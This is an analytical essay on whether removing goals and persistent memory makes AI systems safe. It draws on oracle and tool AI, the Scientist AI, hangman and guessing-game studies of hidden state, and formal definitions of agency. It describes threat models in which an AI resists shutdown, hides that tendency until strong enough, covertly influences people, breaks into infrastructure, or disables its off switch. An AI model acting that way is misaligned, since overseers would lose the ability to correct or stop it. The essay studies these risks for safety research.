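# Agency and persistent internal state as criteria for the safety of AI systems

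## The proposal to make AI safe by removing goals and memory

Some AI safety researchers try to tell dangerous AI systems from harmless ones by two properties, agency and persistent internal state. An agent, roughly, acts on its surroundings to bring something about. A system has persistent internal state when something it retains from one use changes how it responds in a later one. The worry behind both criteria is loss of control, meaning that a very capable system might pursue aims of its own and the people running it might be unable to stop it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so a system with goals would tend to resist shutdown, and while it was weaker than the humans around it, it would do best to hide this tendency. The proposal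 is to prevent this by building systems with no goals of their own or no memory in which to keep one.

### How a language model learns and runs

The systems under discussion are mostly neural networks, and mostly language models. A neural network is a large calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it maps inputs to outputs. A language model's input is its context, which can include the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In one pass through the network, these numbers go through the layers in order, each layer mixing and rescaling them according to its weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary being the next one. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most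 of its probability on "Paris".

Each pass through the network produces probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 passes. The weights stay fixed while the context grows.

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to improve some score. In deployment, when people use the finished system, the weights normally stay the same no matter how many questions the model answers, until its developer trains a new version.

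Developers use two broad kinds of training. In training by prediction, the algorithm gives the network a passage of existing text and computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. The network's outputs cannot alter this text.

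In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer or a move and receives a numerical score from a source such as a human rater, a test suite or the rules of a game. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a task has many steps, the score is usually the sum of the rewards from every step, with later rewards counting for less, so a move can score well because of what it makes possible later. Researchers call the resulting rule, which maps what the system has observed to what it does, a policy. Developers generally train current assistants by prediction first and then by reward.

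A model on its own only turns text into probabilities. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, stores its outputs and carries out actions. If a user asks for a bug fix, the scaffold puts the request and a list of files into the context and calls the model. The model outputs the name of a file to open, and the scaffold opens it, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. After tens or hundreds of calls, the model outputs an edit, and the scaffold saves it, runs the program's tests and feeds the results back in. The model and scaffold together can fix the bug, even though the model only maps a context to probabilities at each step.

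### From oracles and tools to the Scientist AI

The proposal is older than language models of this kind. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They feared that a system far more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and they reported that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The oracle may well have goals, but the design restricts its means of acting on them.

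Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), wanted to remove the goals too. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. On his account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but argued that it has no reason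 to deceive anyone. It also takes D as fixed, though it can display a suggestion to collect more data if that would help.

All this depends on programmers being able to separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky thought they could, since practically all existing software allowed it, though he was not highly confident that intelligence in general divides this way. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed the tool as an oracle after all, one that makes plans and does not modify itself. Another forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, argued that someone who asks a very capable tool for the best plan has an especially useful resource in the tool itself, so for a great many goals the best plan will be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might simply lead people to consult the tool often and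 always follow its advice.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) moved the discussion from single machines to services. It described advanced AI as a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks, with agents as one class of product among others. His main example was a translation system, whose task ends once it has translated a text. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would improve the translation, but Drexler saw no reason why that knowledge by itself should lead to strategic behaviour.

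Drexler added the element of time to the proposal. He argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful mainly to systems whose goals are indefinite in scope and extend into the indefinite future, and that a system with a bounded, episodic task need not have such goals. He also separated learning from use, since a system can change profoundly during development and then stay fixed once it is in use. He left open which tasks would naturally be bounded and episodic.

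The most developed version of the proposal is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025 and the organisation LawZero is building. A neural network has no "execute" instruction that a programmer could replace with another, as Karnofsky imagined. If it has goals, they lie somewhere in the weights, so the designers of the Scientist AI work on the training. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable statements are and whose training carries no signal about the effects of its predictions on the world. The plan also covers memory. Bengio and colleagues list the absence of persistent recurrence, internal or external, among their measures against unintended agency. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), states the safety case mathematically.

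### The argument from memory

This history contains two separate arguments, each of which is clearer as a list of premises. The argument from memory owes much to Drexler's idea of episodic services, and a similar argument appeared in a 2023 forum exchange about stateless systems.

1. The harms at issue, such as evading shutdown or taking control away from people, require many coordinated steps.
2. The steps stay coordinated only if one goal lasts through all of them.
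3. A goal lasts from one step to the next only if the system carries state between the steps.
4. The system carries no state between steps.
5. Therefore the system cannot bring about those harms.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so any dispute must be about the premises. The claim about many steps fits the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe, which take more than a single bad answer. In them, a system covertly influences leaders and public opinion, pays people to complete tasks, breaks into critical infrastructure, and behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

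The claim that coordination needs a persistent goal resembles a point made by Fornasiere and colleagues, who observe that pursuing a persistent goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, each adapted to circumstances. They argue from this that a network with random starting weights is very unlikely to have such a goal. The argument from memory depends on the converse, that coordinated choices always have a persistent goal behind them.

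In premise 3, "state" means whatever a system retains from past inputs that changes how it responds to later ones. The premise is a general claim about what it takes to keep a goal over time, and it is appealing because a person who forgot a plan every few minutes would struggle to carry it out. Premise 4 is an engineering claim that someone with access to the system can check, once they have decided whether "the system" means the network alone or the network together with its scaffold.

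### The argument from agency

The other argument starts from what a system would need in order to do such things at all.

1. The harms at issue require affordances (the actions available to a system and the effects they can have), goal-directedness and intelligence, all together.
2. Training for prediction supplies no goal about how the world should turn out.
3. Nothing else supplies such a goal, in training or in use.
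4. Therefore a system trained only to predict lacks one of the three, and cannot bring about those harms.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which short statements of the argument tend to leave out. Fornasiere and colleagues recognize this. In their view, a language model that has learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but developers can easily make it goal-directed with a scaffold, further training to follow instructions, or reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor for which premise 3 would be true.

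Their conclusion is also more modest than the one in the list. They treat affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as matters of degree, and they say that removing any one of them "substantially reduces the associated risks". On that reading, the argument supports a lower probability of disaster. How much lower depends on how much goal-directedness remains, and "cannot" holds only if none remains. LawZero's plan also restricts the system's affordances, so it does not rely solely on removing goals.

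A system can meet one criterion and fail the other. A chess network that takes only the current board as input keeps no memory between moves, but its makers trained it to win, so only the argument from memory could apply to it. Only the argument from goals could apply to a weather model that learned purely by prediction and keeps a running record of last week's readings.

### What neither argument claims to exclude

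Both arguments concern a system that pursues its own aims, but people can also do harm with a system that has none. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks the Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon, and they say that handling such requests requires technical guardrails, security around the system and laws. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about matters of fact and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The restriction on questions about agents would block a user who asks what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesise LSD. Another copy of the system would estimate how likely each answer was to cause harm and filter out the dangerous ones. Drexler also counted empowering bad actors among the risks of AI services.

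An AI system without goals or memory can also make honest mistakes. Karnofsky's tool can misinterpret the question. A predictor can give a drug a high probability of being safe because the trials in its data were poor, and a doctor may act on that figure. Fornasiere and colleagues note that self-driving cars and coding agents already cause harm by making mistakes faster than anyone can check them, which requires no hidden aim.

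People can also build an agent around the system, out of malice or because an agent is more useful. In the method Bengio and colleagues describe, someone asks the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, does it, feeds the resulting observations back in, and asks again. A scaffold can run that loop without a person. One of the three intended uses of their predictor, the Scientist AI, is as a guardrail for agents. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit that people have set. The agent still has its goals and memory, and the two arguments cover only the predictor.

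## What counts as state in a learning system

The argument from memory includes the engineering claim that the system carries no state between steps. Checking this claim requires a definition of state that works for both a thermostat and a neural network. Automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract machines, has one. A system's history is the sequence of inputs it has received and outputs it has given. Two histories leave the system in the same state if, after either one, it would respond in the same way to every possible sequence of future inputs.

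Where a system responds partly at random, "the same" means that each possible response has the same probability. Write *h* and *h*′ for two histories, *x* for a sequence of future inputs and *y* for the responses. The histories are equivalent when

Pr(*y* | *x*, *h*) = Pr(*y* | *x*, *h*′) for every *x* and *y*.

A state is a group of equivalent histories. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, build a general theory of information processing on such groups. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply this grouping to agents, treating histories as equivalent if they lead to the same action probabilities under every possible series of observations. A system with *N* states needs log₂ *N* bits to record which one it is in. A stateless system has only one state, because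 its history makes no difference to it.

State is different from predictability. In Barnett and Crutchfield's simplest example, a biased coin, past tosses don't help predict the next one, so the process has one state and stores zero bits even though it is hard to predict. A process that alternates 0 and 1 forever is perfectly predictable but stores one bit. In another of their examples, 1s come only in blocks of even length with 0s between them. Whether a 0 can come next depends on the number of 1s since the last 0, which may be any distance back. Only whether that number is odd or even matters, so a single bit can carry information forward from arbitrarily long ago.

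### The order test

The definition leads to a simple experiment. Suppose a tester puts *n* queries to a stateless system. Each response depends only on its own query, so the probability of the full set of responses is a product:

Pr(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Pr(*y*₁ | *x*₁) × … × Pr(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ).

A stateless system's answer to a query depends only on that query. The probability of a set of answers is therefore the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, which is the same for any order of the queries. A tester can check for state by putting the same hundred questions to fresh copies of a system in different orders. If the answers to some question vary with what came before it by more than chance would explain, the system has state.

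A system can pass the test and still have state. The tester may have left out the one input that changes the state, such as a password, or the system may have settled something before the first question. For example, a machine might pick a number from 1 to 10 at random when someone switches it on, then answer questions about it correctly. The answer to "Is it 3?" is yes one time in ten, wherever the question comes in the order. The product formula still reveals the machine's state, because a yes to 3 rules out a yes to 7, so the answers are not independent. A careful tester would look for correlations between answers as well as effects of order.

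### A thermostat with and without memory

A thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise has one state, because its output depends only on the current reading. A reading of 18 turns the heating on, and readings of 20 and 22 turn it off, whatever order they come in.

A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 would repeatedly switch the heating on and off as the temperature wavered around 20. A thermostat with two thresholds avoids this by switching on at 19, switching off at 21 and leaving the heating unchanged in between. Readings of 18, 20 and 22 then give on, on, off, while the same readings in reverse give off, off, on. The reading of 20 gives a different result in each order, so this thermostat fails the order test. Its histories fall into two groups, those that left the heating on and those that left it off, and one bit records which.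 That bit stays the same for as long as the room stays between the thresholds, even if that is a week.

A system can easily qualify as having state, so doing so is very little evidence that it is dangerous. Showing that a system has no state can still give a safety argument some support.

### Where a language model system holds information

A language model system has several places to hold information, and they differ a lot in how long the information lasts.

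| Place | What puts information there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed in use | Training | Until the developer replaces the model |
| Activations | One pass through the network | That pass, apart from what the software caches |
| Attention cache | Each token the model processes | Until the software clears it; the text can rebuild it |
| Context | The user, the model's own outputs and the scaffold | As long as the software keeps sending it |
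| Recurrent state | Each token, which updates a list of fixed size | Until the software resets it |
| Stored notes | The scaffold, often at the model's request | Until someone deletes them |
| Weights updated in use | A learning rule that runs during deployment | Until an update overwrites them or the software resets them |

Fixed weights hold a great deal of information, but queries don't change them, so they hold no record of which queries the system has received. They count as state only if the system's history includes training. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exclude fixed weights from their survey, *Memory for Large Language Models*, for a similar reason. They focus on memory that changes over time or actively stores and retrieves what the system has encountered.

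Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes during each pass. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that, within a single response, a model's activations settle on an answer before the model writes it, even when the answer is wrong.

The attention cache is less like memory than it appears, because it adds no information to the text. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, and the calculations for later tokens use them. The software saves these lists in the cache so that it does not have to compute them again. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that, with fixed weights, the tokens processed so far determine the model's computational state. If someone deleted the cache and ran the same text through again, the model would produce the same numbers,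 apart from small rounding differences.

Shkolnikov applies this to a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, and draws only the final answer at random. Repeated games can then end in different numbers. But the text up to the last question, and therefore the model's internal values, were the same in every game, so the model could not have chosen different numbers in different games before the final draw.

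### The model alone and the model with its transcript

The same computation in a chat system can correctly be described as stateless or as having state, depending on whether the system is defined as the model alone or the model plus its transcript. Ordinary chat software sends the earlier conversation along with every new message. If a user writes "My name is Ana" and later asks "What is my name?", the model receives both lines as one input. The model alone is stateless because its input is the whole context, and the same context always gives the same probabilities. If the system includes the transcript, its input is only the latest message. It then has state because its response to "What is my name?" depends on what came earlier.

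Baltieri and colleagues formally define separate states for the agent, its environment and the two together, all from a single record of actions and observations. These states generally do not match. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a coin toss, another leaves it alone, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. Predicting the readings under every possible series of actions takes infinitely many states, because a long run without a reset can keep shifting the best estimate of the bit. They connect this environment to a controller with three internal modes that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. The combined system has finitely many states because the long runs never happen. The number of states therefore also depends on which inputs can occur, and a tester who tries only ordinary inputs may find fewer states than the system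 has.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, correctly argue that a language model remains stateless even when software feeds earlier exchanges back into it. They also call agents that use such models "ontologically stateless", despite external memory and tools. This is wrong under the definition from automata theory, since its past affects how the agent as a whole responds. Their more useful point is that the apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or shortens the earlier text, which gives whoever manages the transcript control over the state.

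The argument from memory must use "the system" in the same sense throughout. If "the system carries no state" is true only of the model, then the premise that a goal needs state in the system must also be about the model alone. That premise is much harder to defend, since a written goal can be kept in the transcript.

### Keeping a secret in hangman

A transcript carries forward only the text written in it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a choice that is left out of the transcript. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. A model acting as host may name a word in its private reasoning text, but ordinary chat software discards that text after each turn.

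Baldelli and colleagues begin their paper with a proof about systems whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose that in a game of Hangman the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses Z. A host who chose "puzzle" must fill in two letters, and a host who chose "planet" must say no. The conversation is the same in both cases, so the system gives each possible reply with the same probability in both and cannot be certain to reply correctly in each. They conclude that no such system can guarantee both that the conversation leaves the word undetermined and that every reply fits one fixed word.

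They then tested four open-weight models, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, on hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. A program played the other side. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it named one of five candidates and asked the model whether that was the secret. All five fitted the conversation, and one was the secret the model had revealed. A run counted as consistent only if the model affirmed the secret it had revealed, rejected every other candidate and had not given the secret away earlier. The researchers did 50 runs for each combination of model, game and method. The ranges below go from the worst model to the best.

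| What the software carried forward | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Transcript plus one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Transcript plus all private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Transcript plus short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly at hangman because they store and retrieve the contents of the conversation, which never included the secret word. The private notes typically took fewer than 100 tokens, so very little state was enough to make most of these models consistent. However, Qwen3 32B stayed at 20 percent or below in the illness game with every method, and often told the player what the illness was.

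The commercial chatbots that Baldelli and colleagues tried in November 2025 had the same problem. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had chosen the word "GALAXY". When the player guessed the letter A, the model replied that there was none, and the summary then gave the word as "JUNGLE".

### A secret fixed by a rule

The proof depends on one conversation having two possible words, so it does not apply to a model that always plays "planet". All of that model's replies would fit one fixed word, and until late in the game the conversation would fit other words too, so the model would meet both of Baldelli and colleagues' conditions. The word could also vary between games if the model computed it from the player's opening message and recomputed it on every turn. Only the opening message would have to carry over, and it is already in the transcript.

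The theorem rules out less than its wording suggests. A system that sees only the public transcript can keep a choice if the transcript and a rule in the weights together determine it, but not if the same conversation could have led to a different choice. However, anyone with a copy of the model could then feed it the transcript and find out the chosen word. A goal that training had fixed in the weights might persist in the same way.

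Baldelli and colleagues come close to this in an appendix, where they note that always taking the most probable token would yield a single secret for a fixed prompt. GPT-OSS 120B heavily favoured "planet", and the 20B version most often chose "python", but these preferences did not make the models consistent. With only the public transcript, GPT-OSS 120B passed 12 percent of its hangman runs, and it frequently answered yes to several candidates. A working rule would have to determine every reply in the game, including the yes-or-no answers, and these models had apparently not learned one.

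### Guessing games and hidden arithmetic

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a different test for whether a model has made a choice without writing it down. The model first agrees to think of a number from 1 to 10. Separate copies of the conversation then continue with "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model has already chosen a number and answers honestly, it says yes to that number and no to the others. The probability of a yes for each number then equals the probability that the model chose it, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

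The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models. These models answered no almost every time, which is likely to be correct when any particular guess has a one in ten chance of being right. A few models had totals close to 1, including LLaMA-3.1-8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085.

A model can have a total near 1 without having chosen a number, though. A stateless system that says yes to each of the ten numbers one time in ten would also total 1. GPT-4o's result seems to have been partly luck, because its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. GPT-4o also behaved much as if it followed a fixed rule. When Huang and colleagues turned the randomness of token sampling down almost to zero, it said yes to 7 in about 90 percent of trials and its total was 0.985. A stateless model that always said yes to 7 and no to every other number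 would pass this test.

In a second game, the model thinks of an object and answers up to 250 questions about whether it is heavier, longer or harder than other things. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without contradiction in 13.5 percent of games. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stable hidden object. But in a control experiment, they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had and supplied the correct rankings, and it still finished only 27.5 percent of games without contradiction. Most of the failures must therefore have some other cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons themselves.

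Another test adapts a magician's routine. The model thinks of four numbers, duplicates the list, moves numbers around, sets one aside and discards others. At the end, the one remaining number should match the one set aside. Without written reasoning, most models managed this in fewer than 7 percent of 150 trials, and the best, LLaMA-3.1-405B, in 26 percent. Among models that write out long reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 96.7 percent of trials. Such a model can pick four numbers when the last question arrives and work through the whole routine in its written reasoning, so it doesn't need to have chosen them earlier. The scoring is also a little lenient, because a model that answered 7 to both final questions would pass, and about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

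The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at working out what a transcript implies. The hangman proof would still apply to them, because even a very capable model cannot tell two identical transcripts apart.

### Recurrent and latent-reasoning models

A recurrent model carries a hidden state from token to token, which is a list of numbers of fixed size. In a state-space model, a common modern type, the update has the form

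*h*ₜ = Λ(*x*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *u*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the current input, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, and training sets the functions Λ and *u*. From a fixed starting value, the text still determines *h*. If the software resets *h* before each query and supplies the whole context again, a recurrent model is as stateless between queries as a transformer.

The difference appears when the software keeps *h* and discards the text. The system then carries information forward in numbers that people cannot read directly and cannot rebuild from a transcript. Zhoubian and colleagues class most recurrent models as having long-term memory, by which they mean that a compact state can summarise a very long input. Whoever runs the software decides whether that state is kept after a session ends.

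Latent-reasoning models do extra computation on their internal numbers instead of writing out intermediate steps. In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built models that repeat a calculation until the numbers almost stop changing. They tested these models on a puzzle equivalent to tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Mamba2, an ordinary state-space model, needed at least 16 layers to track 32 rearrangements, and at that size it failed on longer series. The repeating version, trained on series of 32, could track up to 128. The researchers also trained language models of this kind with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

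Models that repeat a calculation for each token can get more out of a text, but the calculation starts over with every new token and involves no random draw, so it adds no information beyond the text and weights. When hosting a game of hangman, such a model might be better at recomputing the secret word by a fixed rule, but it still could not keep different words in two games with identical transcripts.

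Updating weights during use is a bigger change. Zhoubian and colleagues list several designs that do this, including Titans and TTT-E2E from 2025 and In-Place TTT from 2026. If the software keeps the updated weights after a session ends, one user's query can alter the answer another user gets, and neither transcript will show why. To keep such a system stateless between queries, a developer has to restore the original weights after each one, and can use the order test to look for failed resets.

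## What counts as agency

Unlike state, which has a standard mathematical definition, agency has several competing definitions. Some count a thermostat as an agent, and at least one excludes a trained chess network. The choice matters for the argument from agency, which concludes that a system trained only to predict lacks something it would need to take control away from people.

### Utility and the intentional stance

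Economists and computer scientists mostly use the definition from decision theory, the study of choice. An agent is anything that can make choices. It is rational if it acts as though it had beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities, and picked the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

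EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*).

A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose someone values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, going without the umbrella has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a rational agent takes the umbrella. If the chance is 10 percent, going without has an expected value of 9, so a rational agent leaves the umbrella at home. Bengio and colleagues start from this definition but loosen it, since real systems only come close to the maximum.

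The words "as though" make the definition very permissive, because an observer can always find utilities that fit. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an old result about inferring goals from behaviour: a utility of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. The paper adds that someone could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The definition therefore needs a further rule about which goals count if it is to separate agents from rocks.

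The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in treating a system as an agent when this helps them predict what it does. An observer can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it would have if it were an agent. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. A spectator who assumes that a chess program wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. Assuming that a rock wants to reach the valley doesn't improve on a prediction from physics. On this view, agency depends partly on what else the observer knows, since someone with a thermostat's wiring diagram gains little by attributing desires to the thermostat.

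### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic if it has three "pillars" of agency. Each pillar is a matter of degree. One pillar is affordances, meaning what the system can do. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot act on the world. An AI system on an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can still influence the people who operate it. Another pillar is intelligence, which covers knowledge, learning, reasoning and the efficient use of memory.

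Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. According to Bengio and colleagues, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The facts don't require this preference, so the system could as easily have had the opposite one. They add that the system needs persistent state to keep track of its preference, a claim the argument from memory also relies on.

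They illustrate this with a classifier, a system that assigns inputs to categories. Suppose one reads scans and gives a probability *p* that each shows a tumour, and that among scans of a certain kind a fraction *q* really do. Training on log likelihood, the same penalty of −log *p* that language models train on, gives an average penalty of

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The classifier does best by reporting the true frequency, and the developer has expressed no preference between the two answers. If the developer counts mistakes on tumours twice, the first term doubles and the lowest penalty comes at *p* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). For scans where 30 percent show tumours, the classifier now reports 46 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier with doubled weights does have a preference.

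That seems right, but the preference is about mistakes. The classifier with doubled weights has no tendency to bring about more or fewer tumours. The example therefore fits their definition only loosely, because the definition is about outcomes in the environment, and preferences about those outcomes are the ones that could lead a system to resist people.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A system that is not an agent can still produce a good outcome by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would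 not change if the pipe were wider.

In their worked example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter then swaps the odds, putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Choosing right now gets the cheese with probability only 0.3. If the mouse switches to the left, it is adapting to the consequences of its choice.

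A further experiment separates the mouse's ends from its means. The mouse also responds to how slippery the ice is, because if it usually slipped the wrong way, it would do better to choose the opposite direction. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that finds the agents in a system. They prove it correct under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can change every relevant part of the world in a way the agents learn about. Neither of these assumptions would be easy to satisfy with a large language model.

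The definition has the awkward result that a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone replaced the heater in a house with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They regard this as a discovery about where simple agents get their goal-directedness. But the definition would mislead as a safety criterion, because if training had produced a policy that disables its off switch, the finished policy would keep disabling it whether or not it counted as an agent.

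The definition is more useful for finding goals that nobody specified. Some researchers worry that content recommendation systems push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from the past clicks of people whom earlier recommendations had influenced. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the user model would differ, and so would the system's choices. By their definition, the system is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

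### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's rule into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. An investigator supposes that a system has a certain goal, predicts its behaviour on that basis, and works out how much better the prediction is than a random guess. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

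MEG(π, *U*) = max E{ Σᵢ [ log *m*(*D*ᵢ | *I*ᵢ) − log(1/*n*ᵢ) ] }.

Here *D*ᵢ is the system's *i*th decision, *I*ᵢ is the information it has at that point, and *n*ᵢ is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. The maximum is over a set of model policies *m*. For each level of success possible in pursuing *U*, the set contains the most random (highest-entropy) policy that reaches that level. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming habits that the goal does not imply, and including every level allows for incompetent agents. For a single decision, each model policy gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best option.

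Take a system that repeatedly faces two options and picks the better one with probability *p*. The model policy that predicts it best also picks the better one with probability *p*, so the formula becomes

MEG = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) + log 2.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| How often the system picks the better option | Average log-probability under the best model | Under a random guess | MEG in nats |
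|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.33 | −0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A system that picks the worse option 90 percent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such regular failure is as unlikely to be an accident as regular success. They note that investigators who disagree can give the score a minus sign.

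Doubling every utility leaves the measure's score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The maximum score is the sum of log *n*ᵢ over all decisions, so a system that makes a hundred perfect choices between two options can score 69 nats. This makes scores from tasks of different lengths hard to compare. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as it does for any goal about next week. An investigator may therefore find signs of a long-term goal by testing for short-term goals.

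They tried the measure on a small grid game in which a player crosses to a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. A player that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored 2.4 for the game's reward, and one that did so 70 percent of the time scored 0.003. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score for the game's reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When the algorithm instead searched for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every goal size. The best policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so it looked as if it had a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

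A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goals, because the investigator may have measured the wrong outcome. The score also covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, and two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them to different places. But any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be about its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful, so the measure has to be about something the text affects.

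### Agency relative to a frame

All of these definitions depend on choices that someone makes before applying them. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency mainly from earlier work in philosophy and cognitive science: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

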